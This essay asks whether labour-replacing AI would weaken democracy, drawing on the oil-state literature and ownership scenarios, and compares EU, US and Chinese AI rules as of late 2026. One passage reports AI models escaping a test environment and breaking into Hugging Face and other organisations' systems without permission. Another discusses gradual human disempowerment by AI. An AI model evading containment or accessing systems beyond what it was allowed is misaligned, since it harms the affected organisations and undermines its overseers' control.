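A government with a register of every advanced chip would still need people, such as inspectors in a democracy or police in a dictatorship. Every government so far has relied on large numbers of people to do its work, pay its taxes and fight its wars. If AI could do most of this, governments might have less reason to care what people want.

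The argument goes like this.

1. Rulers need people's labour, taxes and military service.
2. People can withhold some of these, which gives them bargaining power. They can strike, emigrate, hide income or refuse to fire on a crowd.
3. Rights, elections and public services partly reflect that power.
4. AI that does the same work better and more cheaply removes the need for people.
5. People then have nothing comparable to bargain with, so their rights are easier to take away.

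The idea that rights reflect people's usefulness is a shaping claim related to Cohen's primacy thesis, because it explains political institutions by how a society produces goods and fights wars. Whether people who lose their wages would have anything left to bargain with depends on who owns the AI, since those who own part of it would be in a stronger position than those who own nothing. The argument also assumes that employers and governments will replace people. The founders of Mechanize think this is inevitable, but Drago does not.

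### Three versions

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, applied the argument to democracy in a 2021 essay, *Is Democracy a Fad?* States have existed for about 5,000 years, but democracy has been common for only about 200. Garfinkel thinks industrialisation partly explains its spread. Voters can easily divide up a landowner's estate, but dividing up a car factory would probably ruin it, so industrialists had less to fear from elections than landowners did. Industrialists also gained from an educated workforce, and city crowds and conscript armies made it more dangerous for them to refuse reform.

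Automation would reverse most of this. Elites would gain little from educating the public, strikes would lose their force, and voters who lived on welfare might demand much more redistribution. Garfinkel estimates a roughly 80% chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies in a thousand years than today, if people and states still exist then.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare AI to oil. A rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource instead of taxes on its people's work, has little financial reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect both companies and governments to stop investing in people once their income comes from AI. In their scenario, a small number of humans probably stay in charge, at least for a while. To avoid this, they want developers to build AI that makes workers more useful.

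*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well partly because all three run on human work and thought. On this account, companies and ministries that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, until even the politicians nominally in charge depend on advice they cannot check. People could lose influence this way without any human elite gaining it. They might become richer at the same time, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems put to more profitable use.

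The three versions therefore differ on how far shared ownership of the AI can help. If the danger is a small elite, giving everyone a share would help a lot. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, it helps only as long as the owners can tell what their AI is doing and change it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies an assumption common to gradual scenarios, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This is a big assumption, because a country that let its schools and courts decay too early might lose the engineers and contracts its chip plants depend on before AI could replace them.

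### Did rulers grant the vote to avoid revolution?

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the rich let poorer people vote to prevent revolution, even though those voters were likely to tax them. The rich could have offered the poor money instead, but everyone knew the payments could stop once the unrest died down. The vote made a promise of continued redistribution believable because it let the poor set taxes in quiet years too.

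A simplified version of their model shows when money would have been enough. Suppose the elite can pay the poor 10 a year, people value a payment next year at 0.9 of the same payment now, and a threat of revolution arises in any given year with probability *q*. If the elite faces a threat now and pays only in years when it is threatened, its offer is worth

> 10 + 90*q*

Under democracy the payments are permanent and worth 100. Suppose a revolution would be worth 50 to the poor, after allowing for the damage it does.

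| Chance of a threat each year | Value of the elite's offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19 | The poor would rather revolt, so the elite extends the vote |
| 0.8 | 82 | The poor accept payments, and the elite keeps power |

Surprisingly, the model implies that a well-organised working class is less likely to get the vote, because it can enforce a promise of money by itself. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe in the late nineteenth century. Germany got a welfare state first and full democracy only after defeat in the First World War.

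AI could reduce the value of a revolution. If automated police cut that value from 50 to 8, a single payment of 10 would be enough to prevent one, and if they cut it to zero, the elite would not have to pay at all. But the model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once people have it, so it does not cover the loss of voting rights, which is what worries most people in democracies. An earlier paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, *A Theory of Political Transitions* (1999), does allow for coups. They argue that inequality makes democracy more costly to the rich, so very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) also issued a correction to the article on the franchise, which is a reason not to rely on its finer results.

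British politicians sometimes gave the motive the theory predicts. In 1831, after two decades of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A second reform in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park, raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million.

Evidence from many countries is less favourable. Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, examined 316 episodes of democratisation since 1800. Depending on the definition of democracy used, theories in which rulers deliberately choose democracy, including this one, fit only 22 to 39 percent of cases. Rulers' mistakes contributed to 67 to 85 percent. For example, Argentina's General Galtieri started and lost a war with Britain over the Falkland Islands, and Chile's General Pinochet called a referendum in 1988 that he expected to win but lost.

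Treisman also reports other researchers' tests. Art found significant evidence that fear of revolution lay behind two of the 16 Western democratisations he examined. But Przeworski studied 348 extensions of voting rights and found that they were more frequent after unrest. Haggard and Kaufman (2012), in *Inequality and Regime Change*, found conflict over redistribution in 55 to 58 percent of transitions to democracy from 1980 to 2000, using a definition they call extremely generous.

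These studies show that elites often did not choose democracy as a calculated concession. They weaken the argument about AI less, because a ruler loses power through a mistake only if other people can exploit it. When Pinochet lost his referendum, the head of his own air force publicly accepted the result. A ruler with automated forces could survive more mistakes.

von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the literature and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause. He gives more weight to governments' need for mass armies and educated workers, both of which AI might reduce. The evidence about armies is disputed too, since Przeworski found little or no statistical support for the idea that governments extended the vote to get people to fight.

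### Being needed is not enough

Rulers have needed people for thousands of years and usually given them no say in government. The Soviet government depended on its citizens for nearly all its labour and for an army of millions, yet it held no competitive national elections until 1989. After the Black Death, eastern European lords responded to a shortage of workers by binding peasants to the land.

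The Gulf states are an even clearer case. Foreigners make up almost nine-tenths of the population of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work. The economy needs their labour much more than it needs the citizens', yet they have far fewer rights, because an employer can send a foreign worker home and hire another. So people gain power from their work only if they can withhold it without being easily replaced or punished. AI matters here because it would make almost everyone easier to replace.

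Pensioners do little paid work and no fighting, but few elected politicians dare to cut their pensions. They have votes, and most younger people expect to retire. Democratic institutions can evidently protect people who produce very little. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who still have bargaining power, so their success is weak evidence about a society in which nearly everyone is in their position.

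Dictators have also needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners seized power in Moscow, but members of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot too greatly antagonise its security forces or the part of the population they come from. Automated forces could remove that check. Designers could build them to refuse unlawful orders, but that would protect the public only if the government could not change the instructions.

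### What oil does to democracy

Oil states are the best available test of what happens when a government can fund itself without relying on its people. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for differences such as average income. Oil dependence at the 1995 level of Nigeria or Kuwait was associated with a score about 1.5 points lower on a ten-point scale of democracy. The pattern held outside the Middle East and for other minerals, but not for exports of crops and other commodities.

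Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil revenue can keep taxes low and hand out favours, which weakens demands for representation. They can also afford larger security forces. And oil can make a country rich without the schooling and varied occupations that usually come with wealth and help people organise.

Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead followed the same countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and several of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy slightly.

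Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Foreign companies had pumped most of the developing world's oil and kept much of the profit, but governments then nationalised their oil industries or renegotiated contracts, just as prices soared. Andersen and Ross found that oil hindered transitions to democracy only after these changes, an effect that a test averaging over two centuries can miss.

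This reply is persuasive because the theory was always about money that reaches the government. Still, they divided the period only after seeing Haber and Menaldo's results, and the years after the change cover only one era of world politics. Latin America also fits the theory poorly. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning found that its oil-rich countries were on average more democratic than their neighbours. He argues that oil money can make the rich less afraid of democracy, since voters who can spend it have less reason to tax them.

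The dispute matters for AI in two ways. First, oil was the same substance in 1950 and 1980, but Andersen and Ross argue that its political effect depended on who collected the profits. Second, their finding is about dictatorships that failed to become democratic, so it gives less reason to expect established democracies to collapse when their governments find a new source of income.

The effect of oil money on living standards also varies. Drago and Laine cite Eibl and Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil wealth when revolt seriously threatens them, as a rebellion threatened Oman's sultan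 in the 1970s.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) wrongly lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. Their citizens mostly live well but cannot vote their rulers out, which is arguably closer to what we should expect in a rich society run on AI if the argument is right. Drago and Laine doubt that even the prosperity would last, because a government that shared its wealth out of fear of revolt could stop sharing once AI let it detect and defeat any uprising.

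### Norway

Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained one of the world's most democratic countries. It put much of the revenue into a public investment fund worth over $1.7 trillion by early 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway already had a stable democracy, an honest civil service, working courts and an active press when it found the oil.

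Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not. This supports the contingency view, since the same windfall had different effects depending on the institutions already in place. It also casts doubt on Drago and Laine's proposed warning sign that the curse is taking hold, which is that rich countries' revenues start to look like those of resource states. By their own figures, Norway gets about 30 percent of its state revenue from oil and the Democratic Republic of Congo gets about a third from mining, yet the two countries are governed very differently.

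Norway's experience with oil offers only limited reassurance about AI, because oil gave its government extra income without replacing its workers. Most Norwegians have jobs unconnected with oil, and they pay high taxes on their wages and purchases. Since 2001 governments have also followed a guideline of spending only the oil fund's expected real return, now 3 percent a year, so they still have to finance most of the budget from ordinary taxes. Norway shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall while the government still needs its people, but no country has tested whether they would survive if that need disappeared.

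### Who would own the AI?

An imaginary country has 5 million adults and taxes every kind of income at 30 percent. AI doubles the country's income but replaces most of its workers.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 240 | 40 |
| Profits from AI | 0 | 600 |
| Other profits and rents | 160 | 160 |
| Tax revenue | 120 | 240 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
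| Share of revenue from AI | 0% | 75% |

Before AI, if everyone stopped work for a month, the government would lose $6 billion in tax on wages, or 5 percent of its annual revenue. Most profits would stop too. After AI, the same strike would cost the government $1 billion in tax on wages, or 0.4 percent of its annual revenue, and most profits would continue. The government would have twice as much revenue as before, and would get the same share of it from AI as Saudi Arabia's government gets from oil.

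Suppose five companies own the AI. Each supplies 15 percent of the government's revenue and can threaten to move its operations abroad or cut off the ministries that use its systems. The companies then have the bargaining power that workers used to have, and they can coordinate far more easily than 5 million people. Citizens can still vote to tax the companies, but a government that carries out their wishes risks losing much of its income.

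If the state owns the AI instead, all $600 billion goes to the treasury. Revenue rises to $660 billion, 91 percent of it from AI, and no private owner can threaten to withhold it. Citizens keep control as long as elections work. But anyone who seized the government would also seize most of the country's income and would need the cooperation of very few people to keep it. In the 1970s, nationalisation likewise freed the governments of many oil-producing countries from foreign companies without making them answer to their own people.

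In a third arrangement, every adult owns an equal share of the AI and receives $84,000 a year from it after tax. The government collects most of its revenue from millions of citizens, who can use their own money to fund newspapers, parties and lawsuits against it. They could also vote to replace the companies' directors. This arrangement comes closest to preserving the old relationship between taxpayers and the state, although a shareholder cannot withhold the AI's work as easily as a worker can go on strike.

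Broad ownership can also disappear. In 1992 Russia's government began giving citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold them cheaply, and within a few years a small group of businessmen controlled much of the country's most valuable industry. A rule against selling the shares would prevent this, but a share that people can neither sell nor vote is little more than an allowance. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it to about half the amount the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

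Kulveit and colleagues make a similar point about any plan that relies on the state to share out the proceeds of AI. The state would gain economic power over the people it paid while they lost theirs over the state. A token tax, which is a tax on the pieces of text that AI models process, has this problem too. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* recommends introducing it before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But a government that relies on a token tax is in much the same position as one that relies on oil taxes, so the tax needs to come with a way to make the government spend the money on its people.

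Drago and Laine also warn that a country which taxes AI to pay its citizens an income could fall behind its rivals. This is only partly right. A country grows more slowly if it consumes more of its output and invests less, but who does the consuming makes little difference. A country that spends a fifth of its output on yachts for AI owners has no growth advantage over one that spends a fifth on food and housing for everyone. The dangerous rival would be a state that spent very little on anyone's consumption, and the danger would be greatest if that state grew much faster than the others.

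AI that replaces workers would make their old source of power much weaker, but it would not determine who gained the power they lost. The same AI and the same fall in wages can leave companies, officials or the general public with most of the bargaining power.

People still have that power while employers need them, and they may use it. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Transformer that severe economic disruption often meets popular resistance. If workers win a promise of future income from AI, they will face the problem that Acemoglu and Robinson described. A promise made during a strike is worth little if the government can break it after the strikers have lost their jobs. Voting shares protected by a constitution that is hard to amend would be harder to take back than a yearly payment, as long as the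 courts and the police still enforced the constitution.

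## Have governments facing the same AI systems adopted the same rules?

Governments have to decide what to do about the AI models companies already sell before they have to decide who should own AI that replaces workers. A few American companies sell the strongest models across much of the world, so officials in different countries are worrying about much the same systems. Testing the shaping claim requires comparing societies that have the same technology but different institutions, and this case comes close to that.

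A soft determinist should expect very different governments to take on similar functions as models become more capable. Once a model can break into computer networks, for example, any government will want to know what it can do before its public release, have someone other than the developer check it, and be able to stop it. A contingency theorist should expect rules to differ with domestic politics and to remain different as models improve. Dafoe's theory of competition predicts that governments will relax the rules that reduce their wealth or military strength.

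As with serfdom after the Black Death, both sides need to agree which differences are details before comparing governments' rules. The regulator's name and the size of its fines can fairly count as details, but whether a company may lawfully refuse to comply and what kind of harm the rules aim to prevent should not.

### The rules in December 2026

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
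| Who may stop a model | The European Commission | Nobody under a federal law written for AI, but the Commerce Department has used export controls | The Cyberspace Administration and other regulators |
| Testing or audit | Developers test the most powerful models, and the Commission can run its own evaluations | Six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December | Developers test a chatbot and register it before public release |
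| Do the rules bind? | Yes, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover | The federal accord does not; California's law does | Yes |
| What triggers them | Selling a general-purpose model, with extra duties normally above 10²⁵ training operations | Signing the accord; in California, 10²⁶ operations | Offering the public a service that could influence public opinion |

The EU's AI Act entered into force in 2024 and applies in stages. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI acting outside human control. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), the office's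 powers escalate from demanding documents, to evaluating a model with access to its source code, to requiring the developer to reduce a risk or, in the worst case, withdraw or recall the model. The largest fine for Google's parent company, Alphabet, would exceed 9 billion euros.

Amendments of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the amendments also ban AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, starting on 2 December 2026.

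The United States has no comparable federal law. Its main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control that each company should set up.

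- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The White House published the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its promise by hiring an auditor by 31 December, even if no audit followed.

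China has no general AI law. Its main rules for chatbots took effect in August 2023 and cover nearly every general-purpose chatbot that companies offer to the public. A developer has to assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. A technical document from February 2024 describes how to test the model. The developer compiles at least 2,000 questions, and the model has to refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Many of the forbidden answers are political.

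On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The cabinet had included a draft AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025, so a law may take a while to pass.

### Old powers for new models

All three governments relied on powers they already had. The powers of withdrawal and recall come from European product-safety law, which officials also use against faulty consumer products such as toys and toasters. According to Christoph, the Commission can also make a developer's promises legally binding, using a procedure similar to one in EU competition law. China's regulators extended their system for controlling what people read online. They had required companies to register recommendation algorithms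 since March 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared.

The American government restricted access to new AI models despite denying that it oversaw them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an order that asked companies to give federal agencies early access to such models but ruled out any mandatory licence. The White House said in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, and the public lost access to both. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch about twelve days later.

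The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and has a strong motive to make Trump look arbitrary. But the paper also quotes OpenAI's own statement that the government asked for the limited release, and that evidence is hard to dismiss.

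Soft determinists can cite this episode as good evidence for their view. Trump had promised fewer rules for AI, and most of his allies wanted fewer, yet his administration restricted two companies' models within weeks of each other. A grudge against Anthropic could also explain the export controls, because the Pentagon had been fighting the company in court since earlier in the year, but it does not explain why the government also restricted OpenAI.

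It is much less striking that all three governments can stop a model, since a modern state can block the sale of almost anything it considers dangerous. Their methods differ a great deal. A developer in Europe can read the law and challenge a decision in court. American developers face standards that the White House has kept confidential. A group of organisations asked Trump to publish them in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). American developers may also lawfully ignore the accord, though not an export control. Chinese developers have to pass a test that protects the Communist Party from criticism as well as the public from harm.

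China's concerns may be moving closer to Europe's. In September 2025 Chinese standards officials published a framework that lists loss of human control as a risk of AI, though companies do not have to follow it.

### California's two bills

Comparing the same government at two dates removes many of the differences between countries. California is a good case because most of the leading American developers are headquartered there.

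In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit, and would have let the state's attorney general sue violators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53, which protects employees who raise concerns and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit or a way to shut a model down, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation.

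Models improved a great deal in the year between SB 1047 and SB 53. If capability determined how strict the rules were, SB 53 should have been at least as strict as SB 1047, but it was much weaker. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. But SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and puts most of its duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, so this objection can hardly have been decisive.

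Lobbying explains the content of California's second bill better than rising AI capability does, though rising capability may explain why legislators returned to the subject. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did several of California's own members of Congress. Wiener left much of what the companies had disliked most out of the second bill, and Anthropic endorsed it. Newsom also influenced the bill. After vetoing SB 1047, he appointed a group of experts whose report led to the new bill's emphasis on transparency.

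### From "hoax" to audit deadlines

On 14 September 2026 Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Fifteen days later he signed the accord and told reporters that it was morally binding. In early October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). This task force agreed the December deadlines with the companies. Trump still objected to regulation, and on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

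Incidents probably explain the accord's timing. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Meta then disclosed an incident, and Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. The accord's wording closely matches these events, since it asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) also treats the accord as Washington's response to these failures. Capability matters here as well, because a weaker model could not have broken in, but it affected the timing through accidents that could easily have happened six months earlier or later.

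Incidents do not explain why Washington chose a voluntary accord, because officials in Brussels had heard about the same ones. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, which were less simple than their title suggested, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office might well have sent them without the incidents, since it had gained new powers three weeks earlier. But on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model. Cornelißen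 (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly linked a recall to specific incidents before.

The same companies and the same accidents led to legal threats in one capital and a pact on self-policing in the other. The obvious reasons are that Trump dislikes regulation and companies prefer promises to laws. Both favored self-policing, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

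The choice of president seems to have made a large difference. In 2023, when models were far weaker, Joe Biden's order required companies to share safety test results with the government. After Trump revoked it, the government only asked companies to share the results, even though models had become more dangerous.

The influence of advisers is harder to see. NOTUS reports that company executives had planned to attend a signing ceremony on 21 May for an earlier version of the June order, but Trump scrapped that version at the last minute. White House staff had believed that David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, supported the order, and the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes them as blindsided. Trump signed an order twelve days later, so if Sacks was behind the change, he had little effect on the date, though he may have had more effect on the wording.

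Europe made its biggest change earlier, when it added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, did not deal with these models. Legislators were already discussing them in 2022, but they wrote most of the present rules after ChatGPT appeared that November. A year later France, Germany and Italy, which hoped to protect their own AI companies, tried and failed to replace the binding duties with codes of conduct. No accident had happened that could account for the new rules, so the best explanation is rising capability, or at least the public's discovery of it.

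The delay to Europe's high-risk rules is closer to what Dafoe's theory predicts, because companies had complained about the cost. But the theory would not lead us to expect the new bans or the larger enforcement role for the AI Office, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists among the package's main changes.

### Autonomous weapons

If competition limits what governments will accept, they should find it hardest to agree on rules for weapons. Even the AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes.

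Governments have spent 13 years at a UN conference in Geneva discussing autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules. Experts now have two years to draft a text, but governments have left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

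Rivalry is a natural explanation for 13 years of talk, but the conference's procedure also contributed. The conference decides by consensus, so a single country can hold up a text that nearly everyone else wants. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks. A majority could go ahead without the major military powers, as countries did in 1997 when they banned anti-personnel landmines after the same Geneva forum had failed to agree on a ban.

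The landmine treaty also supports Dafoe's view of how such agreements end. The United States, Russia and China never joined it. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, decided to leave, saying they needed mines for their defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons that only the less threatened countries signed might last only as long as those countries felt safe.

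### Why the comparison is weak evidence

Governments copy one another. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed an AI bill stricter than California's SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's. California had taken its threshold of 10²⁶ operations from Biden's order. Companies also spread ideas. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies by mid-2024, and European officials, California legislators and the White House have since asked developers for similar policies. If these rules look alike, it may be because the same few companies helped to write them.

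The United States and China have most of the leading developers, while the EU mainly regulates foreign ones and so has less to lose by being strict. The three also differ in their legal traditions, and China has no competitive elections. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences explains their rules. Japan and South Korea are easier to compare, because both are rich democracies that rely on American protection and have no company among the leading AI developers. Japan's AI law of 2025 carries no penalties. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, has binding duties and small fines, though the government promised a grace period of at least a year before collecting any. The contrast favours the contingency view, but it comes from only one pair of countries, and both laws are new.

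The technology also changed while governments were writing the rules. European officials started in 2021 with rules for software that screens job applicants or recognises faces, China's regulators wrote theirs for the chatbots of 2023, and the US government was reacting in 2026 to models that could hack. Some of the rules may differ because they were written at different times. The three governments don't face exactly the same products either. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, and Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions of their models are available in the EU.

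Written rules can also differ greatly from what officials do. The EU AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only 8 of the 27 member states had told the Commission which national office would be its contact for enforcement. The closest precedent is the EU's law on large online platforms. Its main duties began in August 2023, and the Commission imposed the first fine, on X, in December 2025. By the summer of 2026, American officials had intervened more than European ones, contrary to what their statutes would suggest. The Americans had taken two models off the market without a licensing law, while the Europeans were still waiting for their power to order recalls to begin.

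These problems weaken the evidence from similarities more than the evidence from differences. Copying and shared lobbying make rules more alike, so they could also explain why governments agree, but they make any remaining disagreement more striking. California's two bills and the contrast between Brussels and Washington in September 2026 therefore remain fairly good evidence for the contingency view. On the other side, the American restrictions of June 2026 are hard to explain by copying or lobbying, since no other government had done the same thing and the companies wanted to release their models. The restrictions remain the best sign in this record that a dangerous enough capability can push a government to take on a function it had just renounced.

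A determinist can say that the differences are too recent to count, since the Commission's powers are four months old and the accord's first deadlines have not arrived. That is reasonable if the determinist also gives a date by which the rules should converge. By the end of 2031, say, a soft determinist should expect American law to require outside testing of the most capable models, and Chinese regulators to test for hacking and loss of control as strictly as they now test for forbidden speech. If models have become far more capable by then and neither has happened, it will be hard to maintain that technology drives the rules.
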